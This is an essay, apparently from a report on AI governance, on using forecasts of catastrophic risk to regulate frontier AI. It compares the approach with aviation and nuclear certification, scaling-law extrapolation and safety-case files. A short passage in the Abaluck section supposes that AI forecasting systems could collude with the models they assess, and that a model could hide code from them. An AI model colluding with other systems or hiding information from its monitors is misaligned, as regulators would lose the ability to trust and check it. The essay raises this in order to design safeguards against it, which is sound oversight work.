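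Each system would independently estimate the probability of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company carried on as planned. A high enough probability would trigger an intervention. The most natural one would be a pause in development followed by an audit. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Companies above a set level of computation or capability would also need permission for training runs and releases whose forecast risk was too high.

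Abaluck insists on precise questions. In his example, OpenAI releases GPT-7 to general users before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards. Forecasters estimate the probability that, by 1 June 2029, an incident in which access to the model was a substantial factor kills at least a million people. People could check afterwards whether this had happened, which they can't do for most predictions about dangerous AI.

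Abaluck also has some evidence that AI systems can forecast. On a public set of forecasting questions, he found that the best models had become about as accurate as the median member of the public, but were still less accurate than proven human forecasters. That gap has since narrowed, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. Abaluck would require the systems to be validated against human forecasters before anyone relied on them, and until then would use human predictions alongside them.

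Ordinary questions are a poor test of forecasts about disasters, however. Suppose a system puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent a year when it is really 5 per cent. The chance of getting through ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

if the system is right, and

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

if the true risk is five times higher. A decade without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the forecasts were good. Abaluck's answer is to check the systems on events that happen more often, such as release dates, benchmark scores and smaller security incidents. That would expose a system that was bad at forecasting in general. But a system could be excellent at predicting release dates and still have no idea how likely an AI-assisted epidemic is.

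The trigger would also make it impossible to score the forecasts that regulators would most want to check, the ones that led to a pause. If a high forecast stops a release, nobody learns what the release would have done.

Abaluck raises several other difficulties himself. The forecasting systems would run on models like the ones they were judging and might collude with them, so he suggests using systems from several developers and not telling the companies which ones. Companies would worry about a rival's model reading their code, so he would run the systems in secure facilities that released only the probabilities, apart from sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies might also hide information to avoid a pause, for which he proposes penalties up to criminal liability. He concedes that probably no one could entirely prevent an AI model from hiding code from the forecasting systems.

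He leaves the choice of threshold open. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require action, he writes, but much smaller risks might justify a shutdown as well. The way of combining risks matters too. One rule he mentions is to use the highest single probability. If five independent disasters each had a 4 per cent chance, that rule would give 4 per cent, although the chance of at least one would be

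1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18 per cent

A regulator could not decide what to do from a forecast alone, even a correct one, because it would give the risk if the company carried on but not how much a pause would reduce that risk, especially if competitors elsewhere kept going. Abaluck recognises this and treats a high forecast as a sign that some action is needed, with the choice of action judged separately.

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to a small trial of the idea with human evaluators. The evaluators had unusual access to internal data, including the company's forecasts, but their estimate still ranged from well below the threshold to well above it. If a regulator had used that estimate to decide on a pause, the decision would have depended on which of several defensible analyses the regulator preferred.

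## What made the predictions acceptable, and how AI forecasts compare

Aviation and nuclear regulators have also had to act on estimates that might be wrong. The table compares six predictions they accepted, including one by Boeing about pilots that proved wrong. It leaves out reactor construction permits because the regulator predicted only that research would settle the open safety questions in time, and had no measurable limit to apply.

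| | Modified aircraft seat | A380 wing | Antenna fairing | Pilots' response to MCAS | Cooling after a large pipe break | AP1000 passive cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quantity and limit** | Spine load, 1,500 pounds; head injury score, 1,000 | Strength, at least 1.5 times limit load | No excessive vibration up to the dive speed | Effect no worse than "major", so about one failure in 100,000 hours | Cladding at no more than 2,200°F and 17 per cent oxidised | Same limits |
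| **Known physics** | Mechanics of solids | Mechanics of solids | Airflow | None | Conservation of mass and energy, plus fitted formulas | Same, plus scaling analysis |
| **Validation data** | Sled tests of a similar seat | One wing, loaded until it broke | Flight or wind-tunnel data from a similar fairing | Simulator sessions without the other alerts | Tests of single processes and of small cooling systems | Three test rigs, one later rebuilt |
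| **Extrapolation** | Short | Short, to a refined and heavier version | Short | Long, from test pilots to airline crews with several alerts | Long, from about one-sixtieth of the volume | Long, from rigs hundreds of times smaller |
| **Margin** | Ceilings of 1,430 pounds and 890 | None in the first model; Airbus gave no later figure | No fixed figure | None for slow pilots | Pessimistic assumptions or a 95 per cent bound | Core stayed cool in the rig with one of four vents disabled |
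| **Independent check** | FAA agrees the plan and reviews the report | EASA | EASA agrees the test cases | Weak, because the FAA delegated much of it to Boeing | NRC review and its own programs | NRC programs and extra tests |
| **Later full test** | None | No second wing broken | None for vibration | None with a faulty sensor before service | None | Partial tests on the first plants, but no pipe break |
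| **Errors to report** | Serious defects in service | Serious defects in service | Serious defects in service | Serious defects in service, but not the slow simulator response | Model errors above 50°F, within 30 days | Same rule |

Boeing's prediction is the only one of the six known to have contributed to fatal accidents. In the other five cases, engineers predicted something definite, and the regulations had already fixed what would count as failure. Their calculations started from physics well established before the project began. They had measurements of something closely related to the finished product, taken under severe conditions, and someone outside the company could demand more evidence. Boeing's prediction had a definite classification to meet but was weak on every other point.

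None of the six cases included a later full-scale test, so regulators did not treat one as essential. Margins varied a good deal. Regulators asked for more evidence when the extrapolation was longer. A seat manufacturer can rely on sled tests of one similar seat, while Westinghouse needed experiments at several sizes and had to answer questions that arose from the NRC's own calculations.

### Downer's explanation of aviation's record

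John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, doubts that tests and models explain why airliners are so safe. His book *Rational Accidents* (2023) argues that undetectable errors can remain in even the most rigorous assessment of a complex system. His earlier article, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), explains the reasoning for airliners and reactors.

The FAA wants an airliner's most critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion flight hours. A single system would have to run for 114,000 years to demonstrate that, so engineers test components to a lower standard and combine the results. If two independent components each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, the chance that both fail is

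0.0001² = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. But a flock of birds can hit two engines at once, and one exploding engine can damage the rest of the aircraft. Tests have gaps of their own. Engineers fire dead birds into engines from a cannon, and still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed.

Small errors like these can ruin a calculation about one failure in a billion hours, yet airliners do seem to be roughly that reliable. Downer thinks this is because regulators really judge a new airliner by how its predecessors performed. Manufacturers change the basic design slowly, airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft, and investigators study each failure for lessons that still apply to the next version. Airliners have oval windows, for example, because two de Havilland Comets with rectangular windows broke up in the 1950s after cracks formed at the window corners. Pressure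 tests had missed this weakness.

Downer's example of an airliner without such a history is Concorde, which made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period, and at Concorde's rate they would have crashed more than 4,600 times. At the rate Cook gives for commercial aviation, one accident in 1.26 million flights, an aircraft would have about a 4 per cent chance of an accident in 50,000 flights. Concorde was therefore probably less safe than ordinary airliners, but one crash is too little evidence to show how much less safe it was, or that its novelty was the reason.

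About 400 reactors were operating in 2011, far fewer than the number of airliners, and their designs were less stable and much more varied. Even if all of them had run without accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would have been about a tenth or less of what is needed to confirm the reliability that regulators require. Downer concludes that nuclear regulators really do depend on tests and models, and that reactors are probably less reliable than official calculations suggest.

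### Replies to Downer

Downer himself discusses an objection from the historians of technology Walter Vincenti and Edward Constant, who point out that engineers care more about making things that work than about perfect knowledge, and mostly succeed. He accepts this for ordinary engineering, which includes much of certification by analysis, and says his doubts apply to extreme reliability. Airbus's prediction of the load at which a wing would break was wrong by about 3 per cent, an error that a modest margin can absorb. Downer's argument is much stronger against a claim that nothing else will go wrong, such as the claim that a safety assessment's list of failures is complete.

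Rebecca Slayton and Graham Spinardi found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composite materials as a radical innovation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of slow change. Downer answers that this only shows how conservative the engineers' idea of innovation is. His answer is hard to test, because he could say the same about any change engineers call radical. But Spinardi and Slayton (2015) support his general picture in *Greener Aviation Take-off (Delayed)*, where they write that long-range airliners have changed only incrementally in fifty years.

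A rival theory gives more credit to checks made before an aircraft enters service. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, published it before Downer's book and do not discuss him. They consider the chance, P, that an aircraft's software gets through n flights without a serious failure:

P = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that the software has no serious faults, and q is the probability that faulty software fails on any one flight. If careful checking justifies a p of 0.99, P is at least 0.99 however many flights the aircraft makes.

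Regulators also want protection in case the software does have faults, and only flight experience can provide it. About a thousand test flights reveal little about the 100 million or more that a successful aircraft type may make, but at first the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. Rushby and colleagues calculate that past flights should number at least a tenth of the future flights they are meant to support. A thousand test flights could then support ten thousand in service, which could support a hundred thousand more.

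The difficulty is finding p. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certification staff how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of flaw, or counting how many have. The count depends on the record of earlier systems, so the two theories are closer in practice than they appear.

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical programs, but Rushby and colleagues write that meeting such objectives does not directly demonstrate any failure rate. This casts doubt on a common use of aviation as a model for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, cites aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as proof that regulators can set verifiable numerical limits for very complex systems, and says that AI regulation lacks them. An AI regulator could copy both the numerical limit and the software objectives and still be unable to tell whether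 a model met the limit.

The 737 MAX fits Downer's account well. The long record of earlier 737s was good evidence about the parts Boeing had not changed, but it was no evidence about MCAS. In an essay on a later Boeing accident, *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* (2024), Downer observes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". The seat and fairing methods also depend on judging which modifications are light, which is probably why regulators keep the scope of those methods so narrow.

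If Downer is right, AI developers lose much of the value of their experience with each generation when they change the data, designs and training methods for the next. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks from nuclear power and other industries. On Downer's view, this would bring the procedures to AI without the decades of service that made airliners safe.

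Rushby and colleagues' theory leaves more room for progress, because a developer could release a model to a few users and expand access as evidence of safe use accumulated. Researchers have worked out such schemes for self-driving cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which bases each stage of deployment on a pessimistic estimate of the chance that the cars will run without failure for a limited future period. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) finds that prior knowledge can greatly strengthen such estimates if the design gives good reason to expect safety before road tests begin.

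AI developers have little such knowledge, since nobody can read through a trained model and confirm that it has no dangerous abilities. Gradual release also works only if harm grows with use. It offers little protection if one person could do great damage by using the model once, or if someone steals a copy.

### Can a fitted curve replace physics?

A scaling law can be very accurate while the training method stays the same. *Predict before you train* (2026) trained models on data about jets, the sprays of particles that come out of high-energy collisions. It fitted a curve to 136 combinations of model size and computation, then used the curve to predict the loss of five models left out of the fit. The average error was 0.26 per cent and the largest 0.66 per cent, which would be small for a simulation used to certify aircraft seats.

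Accuracy falls as the curve extends further, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains, because any error in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance. Suppose the exponent is uncertain by 0.005. The part of the loss that more computation can remove is then uncertain by about

0.005 × ln(10) ≈ 1.2 per cent

for a model with ten times the computation of the largest one in the fit, and by

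0.005 × ln(10,000) ≈ 4.6 per cent

for one with 10,000 times as much. These figures assume that the curve has the right shape and that the developer knows the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. A change in the data or the training method can also produce a different curve, and more small runs with the old method would not reveal it.

Physical laws are most useful to engineers when a design goes beyond what has been tested. When Westinghouse enlarged the AP600, the NRC's staff could use those laws to work out which measurements were missing before anyone had built the larger plant. AI developers have no equation for predicting which ability a larger model will gain or where a trend will break.

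Reactor programs contain both physical laws and formulas for boiling that are fitted to experiments. A scaling law is more like the fitted formulas, which the NRC generally tells companies not to use outside the range of those experiments. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss shows that a fitted curve can sometimes predict accurately much further beyond its data than that rule would allow. If the method stays the same, a scaling law can largely substitute for a physical law in predicting loss. It can't predict an ability that none of the smaller models has, because there are no results to fit.

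### What a test score stands for

Engineers also rely on proxy measures. The FAA judges head injuries from the acceleration of a dummy's head, and the NRC uses a temperature limit to mark the point at which fuel cladding may become too brittle. Experiments supported the link between temperature and brittleness, but it proved unreliable for cladding that had spent years in a reactor.

A benchmark score needs the same kind of link to the danger it represents. Developers can establish part of that link with "human uplift" studies, which Barnett and Thiergart describe as measuring how far a model helps people with harmful tasks. Researchers could give some volunteers a model and others only ordinary tools, then have both groups attempt a safe version of the task. If models with higher scores consistently helped people more, across several generations, a regulator could treat a predicted score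 as evidence of danger.

These studies cover only existing models and dangers that somebody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a forecaster also has to consider threats that only the next model could exploit. They are more hopeful about forecasts of misuse by people than about forecasts of AI systems acting on their own, and they take the same view of the tests themselves.

Even a well-chosen score could not be checked against a legal limit, because none of the AI laws described in the previous section sets a figure for how much help with a biological weapon is too much. An aircraft seat, by contrast, fails if its head injury score exceeds 1,000. Without such a limit, an AI developer also cannot show a safety margin.

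### Is the next model ever inside the validation domain?

A company that trains a modest model by familiar methods, with no more computation than many earlier models used, is in much the same position as a manufacturer modifying a tested aircraft. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses results from public leaderboards of downloadable models to calculate ranges that should contain 95 per cent of scores. Nearly all the actual scores fell inside these ranges. The ranges were narrow on most tests but wide on two, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A regulator concerned about biological weapons would want a narrow range on that kind of test.

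A new leading model usually combines more computation with new methods and data, like an aircraft that is both heavier than its predecessor and made of a new material. Regulators most need forecasts of whether a model will do something no earlier model could do, but these forecasts have the least validation because they fall outside the validation domain by definition.

### Why ten good forecasts are not enough

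A regulator might set all this aside and judge a developer by its record. Suppose a developer has made ten independent forecasts, each with upper and lower bounds, and all ten results fell within them. A method that succeeds only 95 per cent of the time would produce such a run with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The record gives only 40 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of such forecasts would stay within their bounds. For 95 per cent confidence, the developer needs 59 successes and no failures. The 59-run rule for reactors comes from the same calculation.

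A regulator requiring 95 per cent confidence could conclude from the ten forecasts only that the method succeeds at least 74 per cent of the time, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

Nuclear analysts can get their 59 results by running a program, without building a reactor, but an AI developer has to train a new model to find out whether a forecast was right. At one major model every four months, testing 59 forecasts would take almost 20 years, and training methods would have changed many times by then.

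Forecasting 59 test scores for a single model would provide little more evidence than forecasting one, because if the developer had predicted the loss wrongly, most of the forecasts would be wrong together. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a similar problem in the protection system of a nuclear power plant. They found that assuming tests are independent can make reliability claims extremely optimistic.

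An AI developer could copy the nuclear method more literally by varying the constants in its scaling law and calculating thousands of forecasts in a few seconds. This would produce a valid 95/95 statement about the scaling curve, but the next AI model might not follow that curve. The reactor analyst's statement is also only about a simulation, but many separate experiments on steam, boiling and cladding connect that simulation to a real plant.

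Testing the forecasting method on small models would partly solve this problem. A developer could afford to train 59 of them, predicting each one's result from still smaller models before seeing it. This would expose a careless or dishonest method, but it would test the method only at sizes where the dangerous abilities probably don't appear.

### A deliberately pessimistic bound

American regulators once dealt with poor knowledge of reactor accidents by requiring pessimistic assumptions. An AI developer could similarly forecast the highest score its model might plausibly reach.

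The closest existing work is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They used scores from about 7,000 model versions, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each of six tests, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models would not exceed, given the computation used in pretraining. At 10²⁴ operations, this bound was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

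The bounds were then checked against models released later. On four of the six tests, the share of new models that stayed below the bound was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On the mathematics test, newer models exceeded the bound more often than intended because training methods had improved. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a bound that ignored computation.

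The method is useful because it starts from what developers have achieved after all their later training, which a forecast of loss leaves out. But Zhang and colleagues checked the bounds only at amounts of computation that earlier models had covered, so they have not shown that the bounds would hold for a larger model. The bounds also allow for 2 per cent of models to exceed them, and a leading developer's new model is more likely than most to be one of these.

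A regulator could make the bound more pessimistic by assuming more computation than the company plans to use. Suppose a company plans to use 10²⁵ operations. The regulator might multiply this by five to allow for tools and other improvements added after training, and by four for better training methods, and read the bound at 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the bound on a virology test is then 60 per cent, and experts see cause for concern only at 80 per cent or above, the company has a fair case for lighter duties. It has no such case if the bound is 85 per cent, even if the model would actually have scored 55.

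For the largest models, a bound pessimistic enough to be trusted would probably always exceed the limit. Appendix K was workable because reactors could still pass under its assumptions. A rule that every leading model fails would amount to a ban or a requirement to test them all, and a regulator could impose either without a forecast. The method is more promising for clearing ordinary models. As with reactors, it protects only against errors smaller than the allowance. A regulator that chose its factors of five and four in 2025 would not have known about the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

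### Permission to train, then a test before release

Regulators can also rely less on the forecast. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme based mainly on how the FAA certifies aircraft. Any company planning to train a model above a high computation threshold would first need a training authorisation. Its application would describe the model, the timetable, the security measures and how the company expected capabilities to develop. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. Deployment would then depend on tests of the finished model.

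Under this arrangement, a forecast only has to justify starting training. Developers have an advantage over reactor engineers because they can test a finished model thousands of times without destroying it. These tests don't depend on a scaling law, though they may still miss something.

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) draws on the NRC's construction permits and operating licences for a similar purpose, but proposes that developers make a safety case for release before development begins. That is more than the NRC requires for a construction permit. It would also require an accurate long-range forecast, which the two-step process was meant to avoid.

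An important difference from reactors is that an AI model becomes capable during training, whereas a half-built reactor contains no fuel and cannot melt down. During reinforcement learning, the model may already be writing and running code. The developer can then use it internally for months before asking to release it. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned internal deployment among the main obstacles to its own scheme.

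*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) looks at how other industries control products before they reach the public. In the United States, a manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it can test-fly a new aircraft, and the certificate restricts what the aircraft may do. A company needs the NRC's permission to build and run even a test reactor. The analogy has limits, because accidents with aircraft and test reactors usually affect a smaller area than, for example, a toxic chemical that gets into air and water.

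An authorisation to train could carry similar restrictions. It might let the company train the model on isolated computers and require tests at set points before the model gets internet access or starts work on the company's own research. The operators of Fermi 1 had to raise the reactor's power in steps for much the same reason. *Certified Safe* also recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints, partly to learn how predictable training is. Each forecast would then need to cover only the period until the next checkpoint.

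Two-step approval also creates the momentum toward approval that Justice Douglas warned about in 1961. By the time a regulator tests a finished model, the company has spent heavily on it and competitors may be about to release their own. The regulator can resist pressure to approve the model more easily if it sets the requirements for release before training starts. *Certified Safe* would set them during training, after the company has spent much of the money.

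### Who makes the forecast

Developers know the most about their planned models but also have the most to gain from a convenient answer, so Abaluck would give the job to outside evaluators. He also suggests that companies run internal prediction markets and give employees money that they have to use for trading. These markets might reveal doubts that engineers would not put in an official document.

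A regulator could also compare the forecast it receives with those the company used to approve its training budget or attract investors. A company that has told investors its next model will transform drug discovery would struggle to convince a regulator that the model will be poor at biology.

Abaluck's automated forecasters could provide an independent check, but they may be weakest where regulators need them most. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. More capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. The problem did not show up when they scored the same forecasts against a single threshold, as many forecasting tests do. AI progress may also accelerate and suddenly change course, so a good score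 on yes-or-no questions would be weak evidence that an AI system could forecast it.

### What a forecast file could contain

In the nuclear and aerospace industries, companies often present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides one into objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argues that AI safety cases should draw more on the methods that safety engineers already use. A file for a forecast made before training could follow the same pattern:

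1. **The decision.** The company states what it wants to do, such as begin training or claim an exemption, and which limit applies.
2. **The planned model.** This part gives the expected computation, data and training methods, including reinforcement learning. It also gives the tools, number of attempts and computation per answer that the forecast assumes.
3. **The forecast.** Abaluck's template has five parts: the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the places and people covered, and the part the model must have played. The company would add a central estimate, a range and a pessimistic bound.
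4. **The record.** The company lists every earlier forecast it made by the same method, including the failures, and says how far the new model goes beyond the ones it used for validation.
5. **The assumptions.** Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify each assumption, with outside experts reviewing the reasons. For high-risk systems they would halt development if the justification was inadequate.
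6. **The checkpoints.** The company names the tests it will run during training, the internal uses it wants to allow, and the results that would make it stop.
7. **Corrections.** The company agrees in advance how large a change in the forecast it must report, and how quickly.

The regulator should keep a dated copy of the file and the fitted curve. Otherwise a company could adjust its forecast after the first results came in and appear to have predicted them more accurately than it did. Cook recommends the same practice for aircraft models, so that everyone knows which version the authority examined.

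The rule on corrections could follow the emergency cooling rule and add up the sizes of all changes, whether up or down, so that a company could not hide a large rise in its forecast behind a later fall. The 30 days reactor owners get to report them would be too long, because a training run can pass several checkpoints in that time.

A regulator does not have to demand the same quality from every file. Northrop Grumman, where Cook works, has proposed nine levels of validation for aircraft models, based on the quality of the data, how thoroughly others have reviewed the model and how well it accounts for uncertainty. A model would need to reach level 8 before a manufacturer could use it for certification by analysis. AI forecasts have no such scale yet, and a regulator could not sensibly set one until it had compared many forecasts with the finished AI models.

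Files like these could easily become a formality. Downer writes that in aviation "simply ticking every box was not enough", and that manufacturers also needed people willing to make expensive choices they could not justify with numbers. Companies will also want to keep much of the file secret, as Anthropic did with the forecasts it showed METR. A regulator could let them withhold the technical details from the public but still publish the prediction, and the result once the model exists.
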